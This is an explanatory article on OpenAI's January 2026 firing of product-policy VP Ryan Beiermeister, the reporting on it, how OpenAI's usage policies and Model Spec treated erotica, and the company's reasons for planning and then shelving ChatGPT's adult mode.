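# OpenAI's firing of Ryan Beiermeister and the dispute over ChatGPT's adult mode

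## The firing and how it became public

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026. Her team wrote the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products. The company told her it was firing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she calls "absolutely false." Anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that before the firing, she had objected inside the company to "adult mode," a planned ChatGPT setting that would let adults have sexually explicit text conversations. OpenAI denies that her departure had anything to do with issues she raised.

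Sex discrimination means treating someone worse at work because of their sex. It can happen to men as well as women and, unlike sexual harassment, need not involve sexual conduct. Much of the press coverage called it "sexual discrimination".

Almost everything publicly known about the firing comes from a single Journal article published about a month later. Beiermeister and OpenAI each gave the newspaper a short statement. Most of the rest came from unnamed people, so how far any detail can be trusted depends on who supplied it.

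### From the announcement to the firing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan in a post on X on Tuesday, October 14, 2025. ChatGPT would permit erotica for "verified adults" from December, with stronger age checks, and Altman presented the change as treating adult users like adults, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says ChatGPT Will Permit Adult Erotica After Age Checks* (2025). He explained that OpenAI had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems, in remarks quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*.

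Within a day, the investor Mark Cuban called the move reckless and predicted that parents would abandon ChatGPT over it, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI's new plan to allow adults-only erotica*. Altman did not withdraw the plan. In a follow-up post on October 15, reproduced by the technology site TechSpot, he wrote that the erotica point had drawn far more attention than he expected and that he had meant it as "just one example" of more freedom for adult users.

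OpenAI did not release adult mode in December 2025. That month Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and commercial products as CEO of Applications, told The Verge that the feature would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, after the company improved its age prediction software, which uses account and usage signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. Storyboard18 reported on the interview on December 12 in *OpenAI to launch ChatGPT 'adult mode' in early 2026* (2025). Simo has since left that post for health reasons and stayed on as an adviser, according to Hinchliffe (2026) in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*.

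After Beiermeister had taken a leave of absence, OpenAI fired her in early January, at the start of the quarter Simo had named for adult mode's launch. In mid-January, Reuters reported that OpenAI had started applying age prediction to accounts ahead of the rollout, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026).

The Journal first reported the dismissal around February 10, and news sites were summarizing its article by the next morning. Readers then had good reason to think adult mode was weeks away, which gave the article much of its impact. OpenAI shelved the feature in March and has not released it.

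Beiermeister is now a partner at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm. Her firing from OpenAI does not appear in the profile on the firm's website, *Ryan Beiermeister*, or in Slush's *Ryan Beiermeister*, a speaker page for a startup conference in Helsinki.

### What the Journal reported, and on whose word

The table sorts the article's main claims by the people who stand behind them.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
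|---|---|
| Beiermeister did not discriminate against anyone | Beiermeister, on the record |
| Her departure had no connection with any issue she raised | OpenAI, on the record |
| OpenAI fired her in early January, after a leave of absence | Unnamed people |
| OpenAI gave sex discrimination against a male colleague as the reason | Unnamed people; her denial confirms that an allegation of discrimination existed |
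| She told colleagues that she opposed adult mode | Unnamed people |
| She doubted OpenAI's safeguards against child-exploitation material and its ability to keep teenagers away from adult content | Unnamed people |
| She started a mentoring program for women at OpenAI in early 2025 | Unnamed people |
| Members of an outside advisory council also had misgivings about adult mode | Unnamed people |

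Other outlets quoted one sentence from her statement to the Journal: "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." In that sentence, she rejects the allegation entirely but does not say why OpenAI fired her or accuse the company of punishing her for her views on adult mode, although many readers took that to be her position.

OpenAI's statement was just as narrow. The company praised her "valuable contributions" and said her departure was "not related to any issue she raised" during her employment. "Any issue" could cover adult mode, child safety and anything else she raised, but the statement does not mention adult mode by name. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had denied a link to her views on the feature specifically, which goes further than the quotation allows. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*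 more accurately said that the statement "strongly implies" adult mode played no part.

OpenAI's quoted statement also gives no reason for the dismissal, and retellings differ on who supplied one. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, published by the science and technology site Futurism, presents the discrimination finding as something "OpenAI maintains." Newser instead attributed it to the Journal's sources, who described what the company had told Beiermeister. Newser's version fits the quotations better, because OpenAI has publicly said what did not cause the departure, while the stated cause is known only through other people who described it to a reporter. Still, the finding is among the firmer of the unattributed claims, since Beiermeister's denial answers exactly such a charge and neither she nor OpenAI disputed the Journal's account of it in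 their statements.

The claims about her objections have less support. Landymore and Newser both attributed to the Journal's sources the claim that she thought OpenAI's guardrails against child-exploitation content were too weak. No memo, email or meeting record has surfaced to support the claims about her objections, and Beiermeister's quoted statement doesn't mention them. The sources may well be right, since a head of product policy would be expected to have a view on a feature like this one. The same article also described similar resistance from others, including members of the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of eight outside advisers OpenAI appointed in October 2025 to advise it on users' mental health. But the sourcing doesn't provide her own wording or show how hard she pressed the point and with whom.

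The Journal cited "people familiar with the matter" as its source on the mentoring program. Newspapers use that phrase for anyone with knowledge of events, from a participant in the decision to a colleague who heard about it afterward. Readers can't tell from it how many people spoke or whether they had a stake in the outcome. As Landymore relayed the description, the program brought together women from different parts of OpenAI in small groups to talk about their careers. Landymore called it a "pertinent detail" in light of the allegation and invited readers to "read between the lines," but nothing in the reporting connects the program to the complaint.

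According to the Journal's unnamed sources, Beiermeister opposed adult mode, and OpenAI later fired her. Gizmodo also reported only the sequence, writing that the firing "came after" her opposition. That sequence doesn't establish that her opposition led to the firing, and no source, named or unnamed, claims to know that it did in any of the accounts that followed the Journal's.

### What remains unknown

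Nobody has reported what Beiermeister is supposed to have done. The alleged sex discrimination could have been a refused promotion, a withheld assignment, a harsher performance review or a pattern of such decisions over years. It is also unclear who complained. TechSpot wrote that a male colleague accused her, and the radio station WCBM described an internal complaint from a male employee. Gizmodo and Newser wrote only that the alleged discrimination was against a male colleague, which leaves open whether he, a witness or a manager reported it to the company.

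It is also unclear whether anyone investigated the allegation. OpenAI's brief statement does not mention whether the company used its own human resources staff or an outside law firm, or whether anyone interviewed witnesses or heard Beiermeister's side before the firing. An allegation upheld by an independent investigator would deserve far more weight than one an executive had simply accepted.

Whether Beiermeister's objections to adult mode motivated her firing also depends on who made the decision. The objections could hardly have been the motive if that person had never heard of them, but they would be a more plausible one if that person was pushing for the launch. Hinchliffe wrote that two-thirds of OpenAI's organization reported up to Simo while Simo held her full-time role, but that does not show that Beiermeister's team was in that two-thirds, much less that Simo took part in the dismissal.

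The reason for Beiermeister's leave of absence is also unclear. People take leave for illness, for a new child or to care for a relative, and employers sometimes place staff on leave while they investigate a complaint. The reports are consistent with any of these. They do not include the length of the leave or whether it began before the complaint, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a sign of guilt or that OpenAI was easing her out.

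It is also not publicly known when she raised her objections. She could have done so in the less than three months between Altman's announcement in October and her firing in January, perhaps only in the last weeks before her leave. She could also have objected well before the announcement, because OpenAI had been considering sexual content for longer. Gizmodo noted that a 2024 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave, had hinted at the possibility. A dismissal a few days after a heated objection would be more suspicious than one many months after a routine disagreement, but the public record is not detailed enough to tell which happened.

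### Errors in later retellings

Other outlets introduced several mistakes when they repeated the story. TechSpot wrote that Beiermeister "had spoken out against" adult mode and compared her with a Ubisoft engineer who had publicly criticized his employer, but the Journal's sources described remarks to colleagues, not a public campaign. The Ukrainian outlet Babel called the allegation sexual harassment in its opening sentence, then correctly described it as discrimination further down. OpenAI fired her in January, although the news broke in February, and she was the subject of the discrimination allegation, not the person who made it. Maverick-jkp, a pseudonymous writer on a blogging site for programmers, got both facts wrong in *Ryan Beiermeister OpenAI Case*, writing that she filed a complaint with human resources in February and lost her job soon afterward. The post also attributes to OpenAI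 a statement about "performance and cultural alignment" that is nothing like the one the company gave the Journal, and it is not a reliable source on any part of the case. Among the smaller errors, dev.ua's *OpenAI fires one of its top managers* called the leave of absence a "vacation," and WCBM quoted Beiermeister as calling the allegation "entirely untrue," when her words to the Journal were "absolutely false."

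## What the product policy team does, and Beiermeister's time leading it

The product policy team writes the rules for using OpenAI's products and helps design how the company enforces them. Brian Fuller, one of the team's leaders, described its work in Frazier and Fuller's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview recorded about five months before OpenAI fired Beiermeister. He said the team is part of OpenAI's strategy organization. It is responsible for the rules on user behavior, including what people may ask ChatGPT, and it advises the staff who build new products.

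Product policy begins advising early, when a product team sends it a sketch of the features it wants. Product policy then gathers people from across the company to list everything that could go wrong, arrange the risks in a grid and propose safeguards. Other departments, including the people building the product, have to agree to the safeguards, which must fit the builders' plans and the available resources. Staff then test the safeguards and revise any that fail. Fuller mentioned no veto power, so on his account, a head of product policy who thought a feature too risky would have had to persuade colleagues.

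Fuller said he had never seen this process fail. But he was then an OpenAI employee speaking in a friendly interview, and that spring the company had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively. Asked about it, he said OpenAI had worked on a fix as soon as it knew, and spoke of "minor adjustments." No report describes such a review for adult mode. If one took place, Beiermeister's job included raising objections in it.

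### How a rule on sexual content works

OpenAI's rules start in its usage policies, the published terms on what users and developers may do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) took effect on October 29, 2025, but the text was on the company's website by October 3, eleven days before Altman announced the plan for adult mode. The policies ban sexual violence and "non-consensual intimate content," such as fake nude images of a real person. The rules on minors go further, banning child sexual abuse material, whether or not AI made it, as well as grooming, sexual roleplay involving minors and showing sexual content to anyone under 18. Developers who build on OpenAI's models must also follow these rules, and their tools for minors may not produce sexually explicit or suggestive content, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*.

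The usage policies contain no general ban on erotica for adults, so an adult who asked ChatGPT for an explicit story in November 2025 did not break them by asking. Tricking the model into writing the story probably did break them, because OpenAI also forbids "circumventing our safeguards."

ChatGPT was still supposed to decline the request, because a separate document, the Model Spec, governs how the model responds. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published in February, sexual content involving minors is the only material the model must never produce, even as fiction. Erotica falls into a less restricted category called sensitive content. The model should write it only in appropriate contexts, which OpenAI says include science, history, news and creative work.

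OpenAI used a worked example to narrow the creative exception, which could otherwise be read to cover most erotic fiction. In the example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model may refuse or write the scene without explicit detail, but writing it explicitly is a violation. Refusing to answer a factual question about what happens during intercourse is also a violation.

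The two documents together produced this position in 2025:

| Request or use | Usage policies (from October 29) | Model Spec (February version) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit story about consenting adults, requested by an adult | No general ban | Refuse, or write it without explicit detail |
| Factual question about sex | No ban | Answer it |
| Sexual story involving a minor | Banned | Always refuse, including fiction |
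| Explicit material for a user under 18 | Banned | Restricted, as it was for adults |
| Sexual deepfake of a real person | Banned as non-consensual intimate content | A "hard line," even if OpenAI relaxed the rule on erotica |

OpenAI gave the erotica rule "platform" authority, the highest level in the Model Spec, so only the company could switch it off, not developers or users. In a note beside the rule, OpenAI wrote that it was already exploring a "grown-up mode." The usage policies already left room for adult mode, so it mainly required changing the model's instructions and finding a way to tell adults from minors.

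Next, OpenAI has to get the model to follow the written policy. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* lists model training among the company's safeguards, alongside automated detection. Training makes the desired kind of answer more likely, but the result can surprise whoever wrote the rule. Fuller said that in his previous job at Meta, he wrote a simple nudity policy for an image generator that banned genitals and visible nipples on women. Within a week, the generator was producing images that met the wording of the policy but defeated its purpose, showing photorealistic people who were completely naked and lacked those parts.

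Because training is imperfect, OpenAI also uses classifiers, programs that sort text or images into categories of possible harm. In a transparency report for the European Union covering most of 2024, OpenAI said it ran a specially trained version of its moderation software on shared ChatGPT conversations and on GPTs, the customized chatbots that users build. The software's categories include sexual content involving minors. The company also used classifiers from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, to scan every image and video uploaded to its consumer services, and compared the files with digital fingerprints of known abuse material.

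The report gives little basis for judging how well this worked. In a section on accuracy and possible errors, OpenAI wrote that a new moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test, but the written part of the report gives no error rate. The report isn't enough to confirm or refute the doubts about child-exploitation safeguards that the Journal's sources attributed to Beiermeister.

People review some of what the software flags. When a classifier found possible child abuse material, OpenAI temporarily removed the file for a human moderator to examine. If the moderator judged it illegal, OpenAI deleted it permanently and reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such cases. Otherwise, the moderator checked it against the usage policies. When reviewing conversations, people look at the surrounding exchange and the user's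 behavior over time, since software may miss intent, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which deals largely with threats of violence.

After finding a violation, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the model's reply. It may also stop the user from sharing the chat, and it bans accounts only in rare and egregious cases, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. During 2024, an automated system recorded each account's violations and sent warnings. Users who repeatedly misused a service could lose access to it or to their whole account, and OpenAI could close an account immediately for uploading child abuse material. Human reviewers usually confirmed violations before OpenAI terminated an account, and a person reviewed any appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes much the same system, in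 which the severity of the violation and the user's history both affect the penalty.

### Where the team's responsibility ends

Several departments share this work, and OpenAI's job advertisements differ somewhat on how it is divided. One advertisement, *Product Policy Manager*, is for someone to design penalties. It makes the team responsible for the "development, implementation, enforcement, and communication" of OpenAI's policies, and says the new manager will build the penalty system with integrity and operations teams. A more general advertisement with the same title is for someone to write enforcement protocols that partner teams can use when they build integrity systems. Operations staff handle much of the daily work, including user reports, appeals and enforcement actions, according to an OpenAI advertisement on refresh.cv.

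Beiermeister's team decided what counted as a violation and helped decide the consequences. Other people built much of the detection software and handled individual cases. Her role gave her good reason to know how well the child-safety systems worked, though the integrity and operations staff would have known some of it more directly.

Public policy is a different job from product policy. It involves dealing with governments and trying to influence legislation. At OpenAI it belongs to the Global Affairs department, under whose name OpenAI (2026) published its public policy agenda in June. An OpenAI advertisement on The Rundown AI's job board lists global affairs, legal and research among the functions that product policy staff must work with. Product policy staff also follow legislation closely, since their rules have to comply with it. Fuller said colleagues were constantly messaging him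 about new proposals in Brussels and Washington.

The team also did not do safety research, which includes studying how models behave and how people respond to them. The Journal reported that OpenAI researchers who had studied unhealthy attachment to chatbots also criticized adult mode, and described them separately from Beiermeister. Stephens (2026) quoted that passage at length in *OpenAI Executive Who Opposed ‘Adult Mode’ Fired for Sexual Discrimination*.

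Headlines called her a safety executive. Gizmodo put "Safety VP" in its headline and gave her actual title, vice president of product policy, in the text. The label seems to have come from the Journal, which called her "one of its top safety executives" in the opening sentence that Stephens reproduced. It's fair in the sense common at internet companies, where "trust and safety" covers the rules against abuse and their enforcement. Fuller likewise said that product policy sets OpenAI's strategy on "safety and integrity issues." But in discussions of AI, "safety" often means research into keeping powerful systems under human control, and nothing published about her job suggests that she ran any. Her Founders Fund biography can cause the same confusion because it credits her with "leading AI safety work" at OpenAI. Her speaker page at Slush more precisely credits her with leading "the policies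 and enforcement systems governing responsible AI use & safety."

### From Palantir to Meta

Beiermeister had built products before she took the job. She studied political science at Northwestern University, where she and her partner were the top-ranked policy debate team in the country, according to Founders Fund. In 2012 she won the award for best individual speaker at the national college championship, the fourth woman to do so since 1946.

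She then joined Palantir, a data analysis company whose clients include the FBI and the CIA. She was a product development lead there by December 2015, when *How Palantir Is Helping Corporations Make Sense Of Big Data* (Rao, 2015) reported her remarks at a Fortune conference for women in business. Beiermeister said companies could no longer protect their data by building a wall around it, because employees now reached it through apps and from home. She said companies had to watch for breaches instead, and that the hard part was using people and computers together to decide which signals indicated a breach.

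Her main product was Gotham, which combines an organization's scattered records into one searchable picture of people, places and events. By the late 2010s she had been at Palantir for seven years and Gotham's product manager for four, leading its engineers and designers, according to Gourley's *The Titan Release of Palantir Gotham*. Before that she had worked directly with customers and in product marketing. She told Gourley that Gotham's users included soldiers, intelligence analysts, fraud investigators and nonprofits that helped police find missing and exploited children. A new feature used AI to search for connections across millions of records and send them to analysts for review. She said there was "no replacement for human judgement." She eventually became a vice president.

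She was a product director at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Founders Fund says she led teams on election integrity and social issues, and Slush also lists public health and youth safety among her products. Neither profile gives dates or names any product she launched. Her youth safety work is relevant to the later dispute because it means she had experience protecting young users before adult mode came up at OpenAI.

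### A year and a half at OpenAI

Beiermeister joined OpenAI in mid-2024. The Journal, citing unnamed sources, described her as part of a wave of hires from Meta who "viewed themselves as trying to ..." She has not publicly said why she made the move. Fuller had also come from Meta, after twelve years there.

OpenAI revised its usage policies twice while she worked there. In January 2025 it clarified prohibitions under applicable laws, and in October it replaced its service-specific rules with a single set for all its products. It also rewrote the Model Spec during her tenure. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents the February version as a commitment to "customizability, transparency, and intellectual freedom," and the company used the same phrase in the introduction to the October usage policies. Overall, the changes moved toward letting users do more. Her team's remit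 covered the usage policies, but OpenAI doesn't credit individuals for them, so it is impossible to tell which passages she wrote, supported or resisted. Her team's part in the Model Spec is even less certain, because descriptions of its remit mention rules on use but not rules on how models answer.

There is almost no public record of Beiermeister's own views from her time at OpenAI. No talk, interview or signed article by her about the company's rules has surfaced from then, which is surprising because she had spoken in public about Gotham.

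In the same interview, Fuller said that adults should be able to view nudity and that private companies perhaps shouldn't censor legal content that harms nobody. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and called it reasonable to keep such material from young teenagers. His remarks are a reason not to assume that Beiermeister's reported opposition was her whole team's position, but they don't amount to support for adult mode, since he was talking about nudity, months before Altman's announcement.

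It is also unclear whom she reported to. Fuller's remark about the strategy organization is the best clue, but he didn't name the executive in charge of it, and OpenAI could have moved the team between that July and her dismissal in January.

Beiermeister reportedly started a mentoring program for women in early 2025. Landymore described it as peer mentorship, which usually means that colleagues at a similar level advise one another. Nobody has reported how many women took part, whether OpenAI paid for the program or whether it continued after she left.

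OpenAI does not appear to have publicly named her successor. The team still exists, and in July 2026 it was looking for a manager to shape its approach to young people's use of AI. The job advertisement, OpenAI's *Product Policy* (2026), describes the team's duties in the same terms as before and doesn't identify its head. Another opening, OpenAI's *Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships*, was for someone to bring independent outside experts into decisions about products and policy.

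OpenAI has since revised its usage policies again. The new version, *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, separates its rules on child sexual abuse from the broader rules on teenagers' use of OpenAI's products and adds an explicit ban on sextortion (blackmailing someone with sexual images). It still has no general ban on erotica for adults.

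## Why OpenAI wanted to allow erotica

OpenAI had been considering erotica for well over a year when Altman promised it to adults. On May 8, 2024, around the time Beiermeister joined, the company published a first draft of the Model Spec for feedback. Under the draft, ChatGPT was not to produce "not safe for work" (NSFW) content, which included erotica, extreme gore and profanity. But OpenAI added that it was exploring whether it could "responsibly" allow such content "in age-appropriate contexts." Reason quoted the company's explanation that people should be free to use its services as they wished if they followed the usage policies.

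News outlets soon ran headlines saying that OpenAI was considering AI pornography. A spokesperson responded, "We have no intention to create AI-generated pornography." In the same statement, which Quartz printed, the company defended "carefully exploring conversations about sexuality in age-appropriate contexts." OpenAI had ruled out pornography but not sexual conversation, and it didn't explain in the statement how it would distinguish the two.

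Joanne Jang, an OpenAI employee who helped write the Model Spec, was franker in an NPR interview carried in Michigan Public's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica* (2024). She said the company was not "trying now to create AI porn," but that whether users might one day make such images "depends on your definition of porn." She ruled out deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people) but wanted a debate about whether OpenAI should always ban erotic text and nude images, since some users needed sexual material for creative work.

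OpenAI loosened the rule in February 2025. Under the 2024 draft, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse the steamy train story outright, but the revision allowed it to write a version without explicit detail. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI described the revision as a move away from "AI paternalism." The company told Nolan that adult mode would build on the revision.

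### Altman's announcement

Altman (2025) explained the principle behind the announcement four weeks earlier in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, though the essay doesn't mention erotica. He wrote that OpenAI wanted people to use its tools as they liked "within very broad bounds of safety," and that staff called this "Treat our adult users like adults." ChatGPT would not flirt much by default, but it should flirt with an adult who asked. It should also help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, even though by default it should not explain how to commit one. ChatGPT would do neither for teenagers, because Altman put their safety ahead of their privacy and freedom.

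In his post of October 14, Altman extended the principle to "erotica for verified adults." MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* quotes his claim that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and, with new tools, could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases." In the same post he promised a ChatGPT that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o," as Fortune (2025) reported. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, an older model, some users protested that they had lost a friend or a romantic partner. The new version would act like a friend and be very "human-like" if the user wanted, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*.

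Altman defended the plan the next day in a follow-up quoted in The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* (2025). He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and wanted to set boundaries as society does with R-rated films. He called letting people use AI as they wished "an important part of our mission." But according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*, he added that the new freedoms would not "apply across the board." OpenAI would still forbid things that harm others and would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from other users. The Daily Beast pointed out that Altman did not define harm to others or explain how OpenAI would treat users in crisis differently.

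Altman did not warn employees about the October 14 post, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a summary of a March 2026 Journal article. The post frustrated people inside the company, partly because OpenAI had introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI only hours earlier. Tangermann, drawing on the same article, wrote in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* that the promise had "blindsided" many staff members and executives. Neither summary names them, so it is unclear whether Beiermeister knew beforehand. People may have been surprised more by the public promise and the December date than by the idea, which OpenAI had been discussing openly since 2024.

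After the announcement, the Model Spec dated October 27, 2025 still restricted erotica and described a grown-up mode as something OpenAI was exploring. This is consistent with OpenAI having announced the change before the work was done, but it is weak evidence, because OpenAI didn't need to change the rule until December.

### The argument and the facts it depends on

Altman's essay and posts contain an informal argument that OpenAI should allow erotica for adults. Its premises are that adults may choose legal content for themselves, that ChatGPT's blanket limits fail adults who have good reasons to want such content, and that OpenAI can separate minors from adults and manage the harms that remain. Apart from the premise about adult choice, which is mainly a matter of values, these premises depend on facts that can be checked.

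Some critics reject even the claim about adult choice. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group, responded to Altman's post by arguing that nobody, adults included, should have erotic roleplay with a chatbot, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*. Most people would probably side with Altman, because adults can already buy erotic novels, but a right to read erotica doesn't oblige any particular company to write it. Altman gave OpenAI a reason to do so by making users' freedom part of its mission. He also wrote in September that OpenAI would extend freedom as far as it could "without causing harm," so someone who accepts his principle can still oppose adult mode because they think it would do harm.

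The claim that blanket limits fail adults is easiest to defend for fiction. A novelist writing a sex scene is doing ordinary creative work, but under the Model Spec ChatGPT would leave explicit detail out of the scene. One user made this complaint on OpenAI's forum in a thread called *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. In the rest of the title, the user demanded that the company "Stop Sterilizing Art" and introduce an age-verified adult mode. The title describes the mismatch between the usage policies and the Model Spec fairly well.

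It is harder to tell how many adults the limits affected. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Spec* (2025) that "many users and developers" had supported a grown-up mode after the 2024 draft, but it gave no numbers. Quiroz-Gutierrez cited a 2025 poll of 1,012 American adults by Vantage Point Counseling Services in which nearly one in three said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. That figure is surprisingly high and comes from a counseling business. It also measures romance rather than how many writers wanted help with a scene.

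Altman's October 14 post also treated two sets of limits as one. He attributed ChatGPT's restrictions to caution about mental health, but *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the company had largely banned mature content for three years. Progress on mental health was a reason to undo the restrictions OpenAI had added for that purpose, but not by itself a reason to lift the older limits on erotica.

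Outside supporters also argued that allowing erotica would reduce harm, since people would seek out AI erotica anyway and it was better that they get it from a careful company. Renee DiResta, then a research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told NPR in 2024 that it was "better them offering legal porn with safety in mind" than leaving people to use open-source models without safeguards. The forum post *OpenAI’s NSFW policy* noted that people were already sexting with ChatGPT and ignoring the warnings in the app. This argument works only if adult mode would draw people away from riskier tools. If it mostly attracted adults who had never tried sexual chat with an AI, it would add to whatever harm such chat causes. Tiffany Li, a law professor who has studied deepfakes, thought the harm might outweigh the benefit, but she worried mainly about images and video. Her example for erotic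 text was its use in romance scams.

OpenAI told Nolan that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 version whenever it could not confidently confirm a user's age, and that adults could then prove theirs. This safeguard depends on accurate age prediction, and the Journal later reported that the system had at one point labeled about 12% of minors as adults. The day before Altman's announcement, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots away from minors if it was "foreseeable" that the chatbots would have sexually explicit exchanges with them. O'Brien reported that the tech industry had lobbied heavily against the bill and that Newsom called it too broad. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the veto prompted Altman's post.

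Thirteen days after Altman claimed that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, the company published supporting evidence. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported working with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognize distress and guide people toward real-world support. The company said this had cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%. If so, ChatGPT had improved a great deal, and "mitigate" was a fair word, since it means to reduce a problem, not end it. Tangermann overstated the claim by writing that Altman considered the issues "no longer a problem."

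But those figures only modestly support adult mode. Between a fifth and a third of the poor responses remained, and OpenAI was measuring ChatGPT against its own standards. The work was about recognizing people in distress, but a user who slowly comes to depend on a sexual relationship with a chatbot may never sound distressed. A model could therefore do well on such a test and still encourage the dependence.

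### What OpenAI planned to build

Most of what is known about the design comes from the Journal's March 2026 article and the comments OpenAI gave for it. Adults could have explicit text conversations with ChatGPT, but the chatbot would not generate erotic images, voice or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026). The Decoder described this as the arrangement "at launch," which leaves open whether OpenAI meant to add other formats later. Even in text, OpenAI wanted to keep blocking scenes involving children or a lack of consent. The feature was reportedly called "Citron mode" inside the company, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026).

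This was narrower than what Jang had been willing to discuss in 2024, when she suggested the principle of creative expression might extend to images and video. Leaving out images removed the risk of sexual deepfakes, which had become a serious problem for Elon Musk's xAI. Users of its chatbot Grok had flooded the social network X with pictures altered to undress real people, some of them minors. Governments in some regions banned the tool, and xAI had to change it, according to TechSpot (2026).

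An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the result would be "smut rather than pornography," which Tangermann took to mean the kind of material found in romance novels. The phrase is consistent with OpenAI's 2024 denial that it intended to make pornography, if pornography means images and video. Readers who use the word for any explicit material would reasonably think OpenAI had changed its mind.

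The comparison with novels is also less apt because adult mode was to be a conversation, in which ChatGPT could respond to the user's desires for as long as the user kept typing. After Altman's announcement, Amanda Askell, who works on the ethics of AI at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote that people often conflate AI erotica with AI romantic relationships, 404 Media reported. She said relationships worried her more because they could leave users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company." By her distinction, asking for one explicit short story is erotica, but a user who has sexual conversations every night with a chatbot that remembers earlier ones is probably in a relationship with it.

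OpenAI seems to have seen the problem, because the spokeswoman also said that ChatGPT would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world, though she didn't explain how. OpenAI never released the feature, so nobody outside the company can check how it would have handled the difference. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (September 2026) reported that ChatGPT still applied its existing limits to requests for erotic content.

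### Competition and revenue

Many commentators thought OpenAI's real motive was money. O'Brien wrote that the company was losing more than it earned and had a $500 billion valuation to justify. Zilan Qian, a fellow at Oxford University's China Policy Lab who studies dating chatbots, told O'Brien that OpenAI was "not really earning much through subscriptions" and that erotica would "bring them quick money." Qian's research found about 29 million active users of chatbots designed for romantic or sexual bonding, not including people who used general chatbots that way. Nolan cited an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that AI platforms for adult content had taken 14.5% of a market that the subscription site OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier.

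OpenAI's competitors were already pursuing these users. In 2025 xAI gave Grok a "companion mode" with several characters, including Ani, a highly sexualized anime persona that flirted with paying subscribers. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nolan that OpenAI had probably "seen a strong demand signal from users." She thought the company might be trying to keep its customers and attract some from niche services such as Replika. She also read the announcement as a message to people angry about the loss of GPT-4o, almost six thousand of whom had signed a petition to keep it.

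OpenAI raised the idea of allowing erotica in May 2024, before xAI had introduced its companions, so competition from Ani can't have inspired it, though it could help explain why Altman announced the plan when he did. A columnist at The Information guessed that Altman wanted an immediate boost in subscriptions and engagement, with the added pleasure of infuriating Musk, and would probably ban the "smut" again when it became inconvenient. Like Qian and Ji, the columnist inferred a motive from OpenAI's circumstances and cited no one who had heard Altman state it.

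Altman's comments on a podcast in August 2025 are better evidence. The video journalist Cleo Abram asked him to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. He said OpenAI could do many things that would "really juice growth or revenue" but would be "very misaligned" with its long-term goal of serving its users, and that it was sometimes tempted. When she asked for an example, he paused for five seconds and answered, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." Abram said one would probably increase the time people spent on the app, and he agreed.

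Two months before the announcement, Altman believed that at least one kind of sexual product would raise engagement, and he was proud that OpenAI had held back from it. He did not strictly contradict himself in October, because an animated avatar is not the same as explicit text. But his August worry that a company might chase short-term growth at its users' expense also applies to erotic chat. He did not explain in the October posts why this no longer troubled him, or why text was different.

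The Decoder, summarizing the Journal, wrote that Altman had "suggested that erotic content would boost growth and revenue," but didn't say when or where. If the Journal was referring to the podcast, the summary leaves out that he was describing a temptation OpenAI had resisted. A remark to colleagues while planning adult mode would be much stronger evidence of a commercial motive. None of the coverage includes an internal revenue forecast for the feature or a message in which an executive defends it on financial grounds.

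Erotica was not an easy way to make money, either. Civitai, a startup that hosts AI-generated art, allowed mature content from its launch because there was "a lot of interest" in it, its chief executive told O'Brien. The site became a hub for AI pornography, including fake images of celebrities. It blocked deepfakes of real people in 2025, under pressure from credit card processors and a new federal law on nonconsensual images, and engagement fell. A text-only product would have avoided much of that trouble, but OpenAI had more to lose. Cuban's prediction about parents was partly a commercial objection.

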